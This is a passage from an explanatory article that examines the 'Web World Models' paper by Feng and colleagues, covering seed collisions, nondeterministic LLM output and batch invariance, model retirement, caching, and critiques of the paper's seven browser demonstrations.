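where n is the number of places and N is the number of possible seeds. The same reasoning explains why a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Longer seeds reduce the risk enormously.

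| Number of places | Chance of a collision with 32-bit seeds | Chance of a collision with 64-bit seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 37 trillion |
| 77,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 billion |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain, with about 116 pairs expected | 1 in 37 million |

Most visitors would never notice a collision. Someone who sees 100 planets in a world with 32-bit seeds has about a 1 in 870,000 chance of seeing two with the same seed. Collisions matter more when many visitors share a world and compare what they find, or when a program uses the seed to identify places.

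The consequences of a collision also depend on what the seed controls. If the code draws all of a planet's facts from its seed, two planets with the same seed have the same facts. If the program includes each planet's name or coordinates in the prompt, the model will probably still write different briefings for them, so the collision does little harm.

The atlas loses this protection by filing its briefings under the seed. If two planets share a seed, the program finds the first planet's briefing when a visitor selects the second, and doesn't call the model. Putting the coordinates in the prompt doesn't help, because the program sends no prompt for the second planet. Filing each briefing under the planet's galaxy and coordinates would be safer. Feng and colleagues don't give the length of their seeds, but 32 bits would be a natural choice in web code, because most of JavaScript's operations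 on individual bits work with 32-bit numbers.

Collisions occur in Minecraft. Players can type a word as the seed for a world, and Minecraft Wiki's *Seed (level generation)* explains that a standard function in the programming language Java turns the word into a 32-bit number. The function returns 2112 for both "Aa" and "BB", so both produce the same world. Different seeds can also produce worlds that are partly the same. The game has used only 48 of a seed's 64 bits to generate caves, so worlds with different landscapes could have identical caves.

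### What happens when a visitor changes something?

Feng and colleagues express permanence in an equation, numbered 2.1 in their paper:

S^ψ(t) ≡ S^ψ(t+k) if location(t) = location(t+k)

In words, the imagination layer depends only on the visitor's location, so it is the same each time the visitor returns to a place, whatever they did in between. But the paper's step formula makes the text depend on the facts in the physics layer, which the visitor's actions can change.

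Suppose a visitor burns down a village at (12, 7), leaves, and returns the next day. If equation 2.1 holds, the visitor reads the same description as before the fire. If the step formula holds, the model receives the fact that the village burned down and describes the ruins. The two formulas give the same description only if the relevant facts haven't changed.

The hash function's input is the location, which the fire doesn't change, so the function returns the same seed as before. The code has to record the fire separately.

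On their project page, Feng and colleagues say that returning to a coordinate in the atlas always yields "the exact same state without database lookups". This is plausible for facts about the planets, since the atlas offers no way to alter a planet. But it would be a serious fault in a world where language agents are supposed to act and remember, because a place can be restored without storage only if nobody has changed it. If an agent left a key in a desk, the key would be gone when the agent returned.

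This doesn't mean that the code has to store the whole world. It can store just the changes and apply them to the original:

facts at x now = original facts from h(x) + stored changes at x

When the visitor returns to the burned village, the program would do the following:

1. It hashes (12, 7), gets the seed 170 and rebuilds the original village.
2. It looks up (12, 7) in the list of changes and finds "village: burned down".
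3. It applies that change to the facts.
4. It sends the updated facts to the model, which describes the ruins.

The program has to check the list at untouched places too, because only the list shows which places have changed. The list can still be short, since it grows with the number of changes, not the size of the world. If visitors have altered 200 places out of 4.3 billion, the list needs entries for only those 200.

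No Man's Sky works in roughly this way. In a PC Gamer preview from shortly before the game's release, Murray said that when a player digs into the ground, the game saves the damage on that player's own machine, while the server stores discoveries and some of the changes that the developers consider really significant. If a player kills a creature, the game records its death for that player, but the creature stays alive for everyone else.

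Developers of a Web World Model with several visitors would have to make the same choice. If one agent burns down the village and another is supposed to find the ruins, both need access to the same list of changes. In practice, that list would be a database, though much smaller than one storing the entire world.

The ruins should also be recognisable as the same village. Since the model keeps no record of its earlier text, the program has to store details such as the village's name as facts, or send the model the old description along with the change.

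### When the developers change the generator

A place can also change without any visitor touching it, because a seed only produces the same place if the program that uses it stays the same. According to the Minecraft Wiki, an old seed usually no longer produces the same land after an update to the game's terrain generator. Minecraft limits the damage by saving the land it has already generated, but new land next to it follows the new rules and may not match. Zucconi mentions the Minecraft server 2b2t, where an update permanently scarred the landscape.

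A game that stores only the changes is more vulnerable to updates. If an update changes the generator, the game's list may include a tunnel through a hill that no longer exists. To avoid this, developers can keep the old generator for existing places, or save all the facts about any place that a visitor has altered.

Even the same version of a game can give different results on different devices. In the first Slay the Spire, the same seed led to different runs on desktop and mobile because the platforms' standard random number generators differed, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion *Correlated randomness in Slay the Spire 2* (rdmuser, 2026). JavaScript's built-in random number generator doesn't accept a seed, so a web developer has to supply a different one anyway. Including it in the world's code also keeps its results the same across browsers.

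Saving the finished place avoids all these problems. The developers of the online game Realm of the Mad God used a map generator from the website Red Blob Games to make 13 maps, then forgot the seeds. Players lost nothing, because the game included the maps themselves and used them from 2010 to 2024. Red Blob Games' *RotMG map seeds* (2025) estimates that recovering the seeds by generating a map from each of the 4 billion possible seeds would have taken about 630 years at the original speed. With shortcuts, the search took hours and found seeds for several of the maps, but the regenerated maps were close to the originals rather than identical.

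In a Web World Model, the language model is also part of the generator. If the company that runs the model replaces it with a new version, any briefing the program hasn't saved may come out differently, even though the planet's coordinates, seed and facts are the same.

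## Does a fixed seed make a language model repeat itself?

Feng and colleagues expect the seed to reproduce a planet's description as well as its facts. They write that it "fixes the LLM's sampling randomness" (an LLM is a large language model) and, in a diagram caption, that this "forces the LLM to output the same world state every time". If so, a Web World Model would never need to save text. The Decoder repeated the idea, writing that a place comes back unchanged "because the math always works out the same way".

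A fixed seed helps a language model repeat itself but doesn't guarantee it. The seed can fix the random numbers that a program uses to choose the model's words, but the choice also depends on the probabilities that the model calculates, which the seed doesn't affect.

### How a model picks its words

For each new token, a language model calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to these probabilities. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number.

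For example, suppose a briefing has got as far as "The ground here is mostly", and the model considers three tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.4000 | 0 to 0.4000 |
| dust | 0.3500 | 0.4000 to 0.7500 |
| ice | 0.2500 | 0.7500 to 1 |

A draw of 0.39995 selects "glass". The program adds the word to the text, and the model calculates the next token's probabilities from the longer text.

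The seed determines only the draws. With the same seed, the program draws 0.39995 at this point on every visit, and the later draws repeat too. If the probabilities are also the same, the model writes the same briefing word for word.

Now suppose that the probability of "glass" falls from 0.4000 to 0.3999, and "dust" gains the difference. The draw is still 0.39995, but it now selects "dust". The model continues from that word, so it might describe buried ships instead of winds full of splinters. The generator still supplies the same draws, but the program applies them to different probabilities, so all the later text can differ.

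A change this small rarely alters any one token, but a briefing has hundreds of tokens. If the ranges shift by 0.0001 at every token, a 500-token briefing has about a 5% chance of changing somewhere. If they shift by 0.001, the chance is about 39%.

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, which makes probable tokens even more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token without a random draw, so a seed makes no difference. But a tiny numerical change can still put "dust" ahead of "glass" if the two are almost tied.

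### Why the probabilities change

The probabilities can change even when the model, the prompt and the seed stay the same, because computers round numbers. They store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 up to 1010.

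*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. They added the same eight numbers, whose correct total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Although many engineers blamed the chips for the changes in order, He and colleagues argue that the chips aren't the main cause. Language models usually run on GPUs, which divide a calculation among many cores that may finish in a different order each time. But when He and colleagues repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was exactly the same. They also point out that a language model writing text typically uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

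They trace the problem to other people's requests, which the server processes in the same batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and therefore the probabilities.

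A calculation is batch-invariant if its numerical output for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Most software for running language models is not batch-invariant by default, so the description of a planet can depend on how many other people are using the same server at that moment. Neither the visitor nor the world's developer can see that number.

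### The Thinking Machines test

He and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. A fixed seed could not have helped, because there were no random draws at temperature 0.

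All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where Feynman's birthplace came next, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 words, according to the rule of thumb in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. So at temperature 0, a short card about a planet's hazards might well come out the same each time, but a long briefing probably wouldn't.

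The two birthplaces are also compatible, since Queens is part of New York City. The model had learned about a real person, which kept both versions close to the truth. With a fictional planet, only the facts in the prompt keep two versions consistent. If the code doesn't specify the planet's founder, changing one word early on could lead to a different founder.

To fix this, He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. The hardest part was attention, in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. For a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software divides the sum evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, for example four pieces of 250, though on a busier server it might use two of 500. The new version keeps the pieces the same size, for example 256, so the same sum always splits into three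 pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With the repair, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly. He and colleagues measured the speed on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on a single GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. Their first repaired version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, or 62% longer than the standard software. They had not put much effort into making the repaired software fast.

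### Which services offer repeatable text?

Developers who run an open model on their own servers can now get this fix in two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, though it is off by default in both.

According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta and may slow the model down. It at first required recent NVIDIA GPUs, but now also supports older ones and some chips from AMD and Intel. Its developers say they have verified it on more than 30 models. Their example uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, which would suit a Web World Model because the writing should be varied but stay the same on each visit.

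Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version of the feature on several small models in December 2025, and none was batch invariant on their machines. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success, and vLLM has changed a good deal since. Still, a developer would be wise to test the exact combination of model and chip that a world will use, preferably while varying the number of other requests running at the same time.

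SGLang has a similar mode in which, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the same seed always produces the same response, even above temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% at Thinking Machines Lab, although the two figures come from different set-ups.

SGLang also accepts a seed when this mode is off. A developer might send each planet's seed with the request, get the same text ten times on a quiet test server, and wrongly conclude that the world is permanent. The descriptions could start to vary after launch, as the number of visitors changes.

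When the mode is on, SGLang uses the seed 42 for every request that doesn't specify another. This would be enough for a Web World Model. Every planet would get the same random draws, but the descriptions would still differ because each prompt contains different facts. The model would also generate the same description each time a planet's prompt was sent. A separate seed for each planet helps only when two planets have identical prompts and the developer wants different text for them.

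Feng and colleagues' demonstrations are less sure to repeat their output, because they depend on a company's service. The only three that name their model, *AI Spire*, *AI Alchemy* and *Cosmic Voyager*, all use Google's Gemini Flash. Customers can't choose how Google batches their requests. They can set a seed, and Google Cloud promises a "best effort" to return the same response, but it warns that deterministic output "isn't guaranteed". It says some variation is possible even at temperature 0.

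Developers can't set the temperature to 0 with newer Gemini models either. In July, Google (2026) deprecated temperature and two other sampling settings, and it requires developers who move to its newer Flash models to remove all three from their requests. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets.

### When the model is retired

Batch invariance wouldn't help if the model itself changed. A different model calculates different probabilities, so the same draws select different words. It may also divide words into tokens differently. A seed is therefore useful only with the exact model that generated the description, unlike a compressed copy of the text. The company running that model can withdraw it.

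*Cosmic Voyager* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in June 2025. Published retirement dates for this model conflict, partly because Google sells it through two services with separate timetables. Google Cloud's *Model versions* once gave the date for cloud customers as 17 June 2026, but Google later changed it to "not before October 16, 2026".

*Cosmic Voyager* appears to use the other service, the Gemini API. On 18 September 2026, Google announced there that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would keep serving them until further notice, though only to customers who already used them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 November. Since 1 December, Google has automatically sent all requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

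The model behind *Cosmic Voyager* was gone from that service less than a year after Feng and colleagues posted their paper. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page describes the newer model as a "suitable replacement". It probably is for narrating a tour of the planets, but it is unlikely to write the same sentences.

Some models are replaced much sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks later. Developers can also request "gemini-flash-latest", a name that Google points at whichever Flash model it chooses. Google switched it to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. If a world used this name and saved nothing, all its descriptions could have changed twice in five months.

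On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. The developer will notice this quickly, and the world can fall back on its templates in the meantime. Automatic rerouting to another model is more convenient but harder to notice, because visitors still get a fluent description. The new description may leave out details that a visitor remembers, such as a planet's frozen harbour.

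Even a world that saves its text will show a change of model in the content generated afterwards. In the galaxy atlas, planets that someone has already visited would keep their old briefings, while the new model would write the rest, perhaps in a noticeably different style. In *AI Alchemy*, where the model also supplies the rules, old reactions would stay in the cache, but the new model would decide what happens when any other pair of materials meets.

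Developers can cause the same problem by editing the prompt. Even correcting a typo gives the model a different input, so it calculates different probabilities for every planet. Without saved text, the edit could change descriptions throughout the galaxy.

### What actually keeps the text the same

In the galaxy atlas, briefings stay the same because the program saves them in a cache. Feng and colleagues write that "persistence is handled via file-backed caches keyed by the procedural seed". The program uses the seed here only to choose which file to open.

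Feng and colleagues also say that the program gives the seed to the atlas's agent as input, along with the planet's facts. This may mean only that the number appears in the prompt. A seed in a prompt is text for the model to read and doesn't control the random draws. To control those draws, the program would have to send the seed separately, as a sampling setting, and the researchers don't mention such a setting for any of the seven demonstrations.

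The *Infinite Travel Atlas* is a harder case, because Feng and colleagues credit it with a "persistent experience without backend storage". For each place, code works out which themes would suit it, and the model chooses one and writes the guide. The place's name and position come from code, so they will certainly be the same on a second visit. But unless the program saves the guide somewhere, such as in the visitor's browser, the model could give Nairobi a desert theme one day and a different suitable theme the next.

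*Cosmic Voyager* wouldn't benefit from perfect repetition. Its guide adds a new line of narration every 30 seconds, based on the planet and the camera's view. If the text depended only on location, as the paper's equation for permanence requires, someone who stopped to look at Jupiter would read the same line every 30 seconds.

### Three ways to deal with the problem

For most worlds, saving the text is the best solution. It works with any model, including one the developer can't control, and the text remains available after the model is retired. A 500-token briefing takes up about two kilobytes, so a million of them would need about two gigabytes. The cache grows with the number of places people have visited, not with the size of the galaxy.

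By contrast, regenerating the text costs money on every visit. Releasebot lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in November 2026, at $7.50 per million output tokens. At that price, a million visits with a 500-token briefing would cost $3,750, and each visitor would have to wait for the model. "No storage cost" isn't worth that expense and delay if it saves only two gigabytes of disk space.

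A cache needs some care, though:

- **Simultaneous visits:** If two people discover a planet at the same moment, the model may write two briefings. The program should save only one and show it to both.
- **Changed facts:** The program should file each description under the location and a version number, which goes up whenever the relevant facts change. Otherwise it will keep describing a burned village as intact.
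- **Lost files:** Feng and colleagues recommend serverless hosting, in which a cloud company starts copies of the program as requests arrive. Files that such a copy saves on its own machine may disappear when it shuts down, so the cache should be in a separate, lasting store.

A developer determined to avoid storing text can run an open model with batch-invariant computation. The company that made the model can't withdraw the developer's copy of its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. But the developer has to keep everything else the same, including the prompt, the software and the type of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different one with another GPU or software version. When the GPUs wear out and the manufacturer no longer sells that type, the galaxy may change. The developer also can't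 switch to a better model without losing the world's old descriptions.

This approach is more attractive as a supplement to a cache. If someone accidentally deleted the cached files, the developer could regenerate the lost descriptions exactly. Researchers might also use it to repeat an experiment in which a language agent explores places nobody had visited before.

The easiest option is to let the wording vary and keep only the coded facts fixed. Velis Minor would always be a stormglass world with crystalline hazards, but its briefing would be worded differently each time. This suits *Cosmic Voyager*'s narration, and a human visitor may prefer it. It works badly when a language agent relies on a detail the model invented, such as the blue lighthouse where the agent left a parcel.

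Developers can reduce this problem by asking the model on the first visit for a short list of named landmarks, which visitors are likely to remember, and caching the list as facts. Later descriptions can then vary in style, as long as the prompt includes the lighthouse and the model mentions it.

The three approaches respond differently when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Saved text | Frozen open model | Varying wording |
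|---|---|---|---|
| The server gets busier | Same text | Same text | New wording, as always |
| A company withdraws the model | Same text for visited places; another model writes the rest | No effect | New wording, perhaps in a new style |
| The developer edits the prompt | Same text for visited places | New text everywhere | New wording |
| The developer changes to another type of GPU | Same text | Text may change | New wording |
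| Someone deletes the saved text | The old text is lost | Nothing to lose | Nothing to lose, except any saved landmarks |

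## What did the seven demonstrations show?

The seven demonstrations preserve their content in different ways, and most of them don't hash a location to do it.

| Demonstration | What code decides | What the model writes | What makes content persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Infinite Travel Atlas* | Each place's position, identifier and permitted themes | A travel guide in one of those themes | Code recalculates the place, but the paper describes no store for the guide |
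| *Galaxy Travel Atlas* | The map, and each planet's type, sector and risk | Mission briefings | A hash brings back the facts, and files keep the text |
| *AI Spire* | Combat, turns and what each effect does | Cards and relics | The game keeps the player's deck and relics |
| *AI Alchemy* | Gravity, flow and limits on reactions | New materials and reactions | A cache keeps each reaction |
| *Cosmic Voyager* | The solar system's layout and motion | Descriptions and narration | A script repeats the scene, while the narration keeps changing |
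| *WWMPedia* | Search, retrieval and page layout | The article and its references | The paper describes nothing |
| *Bookshelf* | Page length, visual style and which details carry over | Book blurbs and prose | A compact record of the story, plus some recent text |

Only the two atlases hash a location to determine what is there. *Cosmic Voyager* does something similar on a small scale, since an asteroid's size, owner and mining data depend on its position. In the card game, the sandbox and the book, the content depends on what the visitor has done so far, which can't be derived from a coordinate.

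### Infinite Travel Atlas

Feng and colleagues modelled this atlas on Google Earth. It opens with a globe dotted with glowing beacons, next to an empty panel. When the user picks a beacon, the program does the following:

1. Code hashes the coordinates and generates the beacon's identifier and other data.
2. Code infers physical attributes of the place. The project page mentions continent and climate.
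3. From those attributes, code works out which visual themes are permitted there.
4. The language model picks one of the permitted themes and writes a guide to match.
5. The browser displays the guide in the theme's colours.

The guide to Innsbruck begins with a visual overview and reasons the trip is special. A three-day plan follows, with separate cards for each morning, afternoon and evening. The last part covers must-see sights, food, culture, practical tips and safety.

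Because the themes are listed in code, a developer can add one without retraining the model. Feng and colleagues say that such a change "immediately reshapes the laws of the world", but this overstates the effect of a new colour scheme and a different instruction to the model.

"Web World Models" also says that the user can visit any coordinate on Earth and expand it into "rich places, routes, and stories". But about 71% of the Earth's surface is ocean, where a three-day plan with restaurant tips would make little sense. If the program places its beacons only on land, the atlas doesn't cover every coordinate. The paper's pictures show guides for Innsbruck, Nairobi, Honolulu, Rio de Janeiro and Los Angeles. A language model's training data will cover all of these cities well, so a village in rural Chad would be a harder test.

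### Is Nairobi a desert?

Feng and colleagues write that a beacon near Nairobi "correctly triggers a 'desert-bloom' theme". This is one of the few statements about the demonstrations that an outsider can check.

According to the University of Cape Town's *Nairobi Climate Profile* (2017), Nairobi has a subtropical highland climate. It lies about 1,800 metres above sea level and gets just over 610 mm of rain a year, mostly in two rainy seasons. That is about as much as London gets, and well above the 250 mm often used as the upper limit for a desert. Average daily highs range from 22.5 °C in the coolest months to 27.5 °C in the warmest.

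Nying'uro, Kimutai and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Climate in Kenya 2025*, group Nairobi with the highlands east of the Rift Valley. Rain was poorly distributed across Kenya in 2025, but Nairobi's rainfall was near or above average from June to August, which is normally part of its dry period.

"Desert-bloom" may not be a mistake, since the beacon is only "near" Nairobi and the theme may be little more than a name for the amber panel in the picture. But if a theme is just a palette, it is hard to see what would count as incorrect. Honolulu got "urban-pulse" and Rio de Janeiro got "coastal-drift", yet both cities are on the sea, so swapping their themes would have looked just as reasonable. To test whether themes suit their places, someone would have to decide which themes are acceptable for each place before running the program.

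If the theme does describe the climate, it is wrong, and the mistake may well come from the code. Feng and colleagues don't give the rule that infers climate in the paper. If the rule treats inland East Africa as dry, it would work for much of northern Kenya but fail in Nairobi because it ignores altitude. It would fail the same way on every visit, so a test that only compared repeat visits would not detect the error.

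A language model asked directly about Nairobi's climate would probably have answered correctly, because the city is well documented. In the atlas, the model can choose only from the themes that the code permits. If all the permitted themes were for deserts, it could not correct the mistake. Code works well for facts that the developers invent, such as a fictional planet's hazards, but for facts about the Earth it needs good data, and a few rules of thumb may be less accurate than the model.

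A mistake in the code is at least easier to repair. If the developers replaced the rule with a published climate map, the themes would improve for Nairobi and other highland cities at once, although they would also need to replace any guides saved earlier.

### Cosmic Voyager

*Cosmic Voyager* is a solar system in the browser. A session starts with an overview of the planets. When the user selects Jupiter, the camera glides towards it and a short description appears in the sidebar. The user can also fly a ship or walk on a planet. On Mars, the program simulates walking by turning the planet under the user's feet.

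The program sends the name of the selected body to Google's Gemini model, which returns the description in the sidebar. A separate line of narration at the bottom of the screen changes every 30 seconds. To write it, the model also receives information about the camera's view.

Code moves the planets at preset speeds and fixed distances, without calculating gravity. The scales are compressed to make the system easier to explore. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they chose clarity over physical accuracy.

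This can produce the opposite of the Nairobi problem. The model may correctly write that Jupiter is about five times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, while the screen shows the two planets much closer together. Some other information is fictional. For example, clicking on the asteroid belt brings up a rock with an owner and mining data. Feng and colleagues describe the application as educational, so a label for invented facts would help, especially for children.

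The paper is also unclear about what generates the terrain. According to one caption, a language model generates the rocks and small mountains on a planet's surface, but in the system diagram, such scenery comes from the graphics engine. If the model generated the terrain during a visit, the program would have to save it so that the same mountain was there next time.

### WWMPedia

*WWMPedia* writes an encyclopedia article in response to a query. For the query "Superconductor", code searches the web, opens promising pages and extracts passages as evidence. The model then chooses an outline, writes the sections and adds references linking its statements to the sources. Code puts the result into a fixed layout with a title, a table of contents and sections. The page is labelled "LLM generated" and shows when it was created, and the user can click "explain more" to expand a section.

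Feng and colleagues compare this with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, where the user has to choose from existing articles. They show the superconductor pages from Wikipedia, Grokipedia and *WWMPedia* side by side, but don't assess which is most accurate.

The same query in *WWMPedia* can lead to different evidence at different times, because websites change and search engines reorder their results, whereas the same coordinates in the galaxy atlas always lead to the same facts. When the evidence changes, even a model that always gives the same output for the same input would write a different article. The program could save each article, and readers could see its age from the timestamp. But it would be wrong to keep every page the same forever, because an encyclopedia should change when knowledge does.

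An article with references is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. The model could cite a real source for a statement that the source doesn't support. Code could confirm that every cited page was one it had retrieved, and a second check could compare each statement with the relevant passage. Feng and colleagues describe neither check. The sources can also be wrong. In the summer of 2023, for example, many websites reported claims that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, which other laboratories soon failed to confirm. An article that cited those reports accurately would have repeated the error.

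Whether *WWMPedia* is a Web World Model is debatable. Feng and colleagues treat the open web as the world and each article as a local state of it. They argue that the application qualifies because code handles the retrieval and the layout. By that standard, any chatbot that searches the web and displays a cited answer in a fixed format would also qualify. In the other demonstrations, code also enforces some rules about what can happen, such as how a card affects an enemy, but an encyclopedia article has no such rules.

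### Bookshelf

*Bookshelf* has interface tags, which change the typeface, spacing and colours, and literary tags, which set the genre, tone and pace. The reader can lock some tags and shuffle the rest. The model then proposes books, each with a title, a tagline and a blurb, and the reader picks one and starts turning pages.

Code has complete control over the interface style because the browser applies it directly. For literary style, the program can only send the model a tag as a request. It can include the tag "melancholy" for every page, but it can't easily check whether the resulting text is melancholy. Feng and colleagues list stylistic constraints among the things that code preserves, but code preserves the tag and doesn't guarantee that the text follows it.

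At each page turn, the program sends a record of the story, including "what the system believes are the current open plot threads". One such thread might be a letter that a character hid on page 12.

Feng and colleagues don't explain who updates this record. Ordinary code can count pages, but it can't tell from a chapter's text that someone has burned the letter. The natural solution is to ask the language model for an updated list of threads after each page. But if the model leaves the burned letter on the list, the code will pass the error on, and a later page may have someone find the letter under the floorboards.

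It is plausible that long stories are mostly a matter of managing state, and the people who drew this lesson have built such a system. They say only that they "found it useful" to keep the record small and typed. A stronger test would generate the same long books with and without the record, then count the contradictions. It could also vary the record's size, since a smaller record uses fewer tokens but omits more.

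*Bookshelf* has buttons for the previous and next pages, and the caption in the paper describes both as bringing up new text. That may just be loose wording. If it is literally true, *Bookshelf* needs to save its pages, because a page 11 rewritten when the reader turns back could contradict page 12.

### Could these worlds be free of hallucinations?

Feng and colleagues conclude that they demonstrate a path toward "hallucination-free worlds that do not rely on static databases". The travel atlas shows why avoiding hallucinations conflicts with doing without a static database.

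Suppose the schema for a guide requires every tip to have a title and a piece of advice, both as text. The model returns this for a mountain above Innsbruck:

`{"title": "Getting down", "advice": "The last cable car leaves at midnight."}`

The answer has both fields, and both contain text, so it passes. If the last cable car actually leaves in the late afternoon, a tourist who believes the guide could be stranded on the mountain. The mistake doesn't violate any rule in the code, because the code contains no timetable.

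*Diving Deeper with Structured Outputs* (Catovic, 2024) recommends checking any product numbers in a model's answer against a predefined set, because the model can invent them.

A travel atlas could likewise check its hotels against a map database and its departure times against the operator's timetable, but someone has to keep those stored facts up to date. Other advice is harder to check. Whether a trail is safe for beginners, for example, depends on the weather and on the beginner. The Innsbruck guide includes practical tips and safety advice, where a mistake could do the most harm, and Feng and colleagues don't describe any check on whether this information is true.

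A fictional galaxy is easier to keep free of falsehoods. Velis Minor exists only in the program, so nobody can show that it doesn't have crystalline hazards. The model's text can still contradict the code, for example by describing a low-risk planet as deadly, or contradict earlier text. But it can be wrong about the real world only where it mentions the real world. The claim is therefore most plausible for worlds where the developers invent all the facts, and least plausible for the travel atlas, *Cosmic Voyager* and *WWMPedia*, which describe real things.

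### What kind of evidence is this?

The paper's evidence consists of descriptions, diagrams and screenshots. These show that Feng and colleagues could build the applications with ordinary web tools, and that each application produced at least a few attractive results. But Feng and colleagues make stronger claims. They write that "empirical observation confirms" the travel atlas's consistency, and that the pictures of the galaxy "confirm" that the design can support an effectively unbounded world. Chenggong Zhang, a co-author, is more modest on a personal web page, writing that the work "prototyped" a framework.

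Feng and colleagues report no error rate for any of the seven demonstrations, and a handful of pictures is weak evidence of how often something goes wrong. If one travel guide in ten contained a serious mistake, five guides picked at random would all be fine 59% of the time. Authors also don't usually pick their illustrations at random. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of guides have a serious mistake, someone would have to check about 300 random guides and find no serious mistakes.

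Web World Models doesn't report a repeat-visit test either, although permanence is one of the main benefits claimed for the design. The gallery shows a series of planets and several screens from one visit to Innsbruck, but no caption presents the same place on two separate visits. A developer could easily run the test by opening 200 places, saving what appears, clearing any cached text and opening them all again a week later. For the travel atlas, this would show whether the guides stay the same or only the beacons do.

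The paper also gives no figures for cost or waiting time, though the galaxy atlas's "syncing" message shows that there is some delay. The narration in *Cosmic Voyager* takes 120 requests an hour for each visitor, so a thousand people exploring at once would generate 120,000 an hour, not counting the descriptions in the sidebar.

*Web World Models* includes no user study of whether people enjoy the worlds or notice contradictions, and no simpler system as a baseline for comparison. For *AI Spire*, one baseline would be a language model that both invents the cards and applies the rules of the fight, without a game engine. If it made many more mistakes about health and damage, that would support dividing the work between code and a language model. Another baseline would be a game with 500 cards designed by people, which players might enjoy more.

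No language agent learns anything in these worlds. The paper has sections headed "Agents", but in the galaxy atlas the term refers to the part of the program that turns a planet's data into text. Feng and colleagues say they built it for "engineering robustness over autonomous reasoning". This component doesn't explore the galaxy, remember planets or pursue goals.

### Many visitors and changing rules

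The Decoder pointed out that none of the demonstrations has a crowd of agents acting simultaneously, and that none has rules that change during play. The first criticism is fair. Feng and colleagues say in their introduction that the design can host "single-user or multi-agent" worlds, but they describe no demonstration in which several visitors share a world. They mention "shared multiuser tours" only as a possible extension of *Cosmic Voyager*. Turing Post nevertheless lists multi-agent worlds among those that the demonstrations made real.

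*AI Alchemy* partly answers the second criticism, because it adds reactions while the sandbox is running and uses them immediately. But it only fills gaps in the table. The paper doesn't show the harder case of changing a rule that someone already relies on.

Sharing a world makes new demands on the code, even for something as simple as a key on a desk. Suppose two agents try to take it at almost the same moment:

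1. The code handles the first agent's request and finds the key on the desk.
2. Before it moves the key, it starts on the second agent's request and also finds the key on the desk.
3. It adds the key to the first agent's inventory.
4. It adds the key to the second agent's inventory.

The world now has two keys. Every rule worked as written for each agent alone, and the language model didn't cause the mistake. The paper's formula for updating the facts doesn't cover this case, because it takes one action at a time and doesn't specify which of two simultaneous actions comes first.

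The usual remedy is a transaction, in which a database treats checking for the key and moving it as a single step. The second request has to wait, and its check then fails because the key is gone. Online shops have the same problem when two customers want the last copy of a book, so web developers know how to solve it.

This remedy requires one official copy of the world's facts on a server. At least four of the demonstrations (the travel atlas, *AI Spire*, *AI Alchemy* and *Cosmic Voyager*) run mainly in the visitor's browser, which is simple and cheap but gives each visitor a separate world. Visitors can also tamper with the code in their browsers. In a single-player card game, that spoils the game only for that player, but an agent in a shared world might use the browser's tools to give itself the key, so the server would have to check every action.

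The delay in generating text causes another problem. Suppose an agent enters a room with a lit lamp, and the program calls the model to describe the room. By the time the description arrives three seconds later, another agent has put out the lamp. If the facts had version numbers, the program could discard the outdated description, but in a busy room the facts might change faster than the model could write. It may be better for the code to send changes such as "the lamp is now out" directly and for the model's prose to follow when it is ready.

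Each agent should also receive only the facts it could know. If the program gives the model the world's complete state, the description of the hall might mention the thief hiding in the cellar. The code would have to select the facts for each agent before calling the model, and the number of calls would grow with the number of agents.

Changing the rules in a shared world takes similar care. If the developers of a shared *AI Alchemy* changed a reaction, they might break a plan that an agent was halfway through. The program could announce the change or apply it only from the next session. For an experiment, it should also record which version of the rules applied at each step. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an agent had become worse at the game or the rules had changed.

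## Is an endless generated world also a varied one?

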